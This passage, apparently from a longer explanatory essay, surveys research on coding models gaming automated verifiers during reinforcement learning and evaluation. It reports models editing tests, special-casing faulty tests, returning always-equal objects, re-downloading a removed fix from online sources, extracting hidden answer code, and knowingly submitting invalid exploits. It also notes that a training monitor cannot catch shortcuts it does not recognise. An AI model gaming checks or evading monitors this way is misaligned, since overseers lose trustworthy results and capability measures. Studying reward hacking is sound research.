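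These tests check only the final state of the code, much as FetchPush checks only the block. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a small version of this problem. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table, producing a 12-digit answer made up of ones and twos. The verifier checks only the last pair. For any task, 1,024 answers end in the right pair and only one of them is correct, but all of them earn the same reward if their format is right. Training on this reward therefore cannot favour the correct answer, just as it cannot favour one trajectory over another with the same achieved goals.

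Checkers used in practice also have gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a set that researchers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests although they behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the task description mentions. When a language model wrote more tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix.

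### Measuring how models exploit checkers

A model that passes faulty tests may have made an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model has instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they are wrong, so any pass violates those instructions.

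OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, when one test had been altered to expect a wrong result. On similarly altered short, self-contained exercises, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote functions that recognised the faulty test and gave it the answer it required, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. On a version of SWE-bench with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand a flawed task over to a person. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

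These figures describe finished models. *The Verification Horizon* measured what happens during training. Its developers trained one version of a model with tests alone and another with a monitor that also reads the record of commands, network access and edits. The monitor reduces the reward for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix online, and the developers add new patterns to it as the model finds new shortcuts. They then tested both versions on three variants of SWE-bench:

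| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

Training with the monitor's penalty made the model do worse on the tests, and the improvement is visible only when we also look at how it passed. However, the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final count, so this table counts a pass as clean if it used a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise.

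Closing individual loopholes hadn't been enough. The same developers' earlier *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the parts of each project's history that contained the future fix. Later in training, the model learned to reconnect the project to its online source and download the history again.

Exploits can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

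*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward remains effective as models improve. Its own results support this within a training run, but the evidence across models is mixed. Zhong and colleagues mostly found more cheating by more capable models, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less, and AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at times, with no clear trend. Training methods also seem to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one whose further training consisted of reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the one trained mainly on examples. Their training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

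### How far the parallel goes

A goal space and a set of checked tasks both rely on a test of success that someone fixes in advance, and neither protects anything the test ignores. Both also have a space loss, since each leaves out some goals or tasks that designers may want. According to *The Verification Horizon*, researchers rewrite tasks to suit the available checkers and drop those that resist automatic checking. Jobs that are hard to check therefore never enter the training set, just as FetchPush has no goal for "leave the glass alone".

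The mathematics carries over less well, because programming tasks have no goal mapping. If a program fails its tests, no simple function returns another task that the program solves, so hindsight relabelling can't be applied. There is also no natural measure of how far a program is from the goal. A program with one wrong character may fail every test, while one that passes nine tests out of ten may need a complete rewrite. Each task also comes with its own code and files, so in multi-goal learning terms these are different tasks rather than different goals in one environment.

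*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes interfering with a checker, for example by overwriting its tests, from exploiting what the checker assumes about correct answers. Moving the FetchPush table exploits an assumption. The robot arm can't interfere with the code that computes the distance, but a coding agent may have the test files in its working folder.

The biggest difference is that a language model receives the task in words as well as through the checker. The FetchPush arm's only information about what its designer wanted is three coordinates. A language model can often identify a shortcut that defeats the purpose, so adding missing features isn't the only remedy. On one set of contradictory exercises, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions, which the arm can't receive. Instructions were less effective in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which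 planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.
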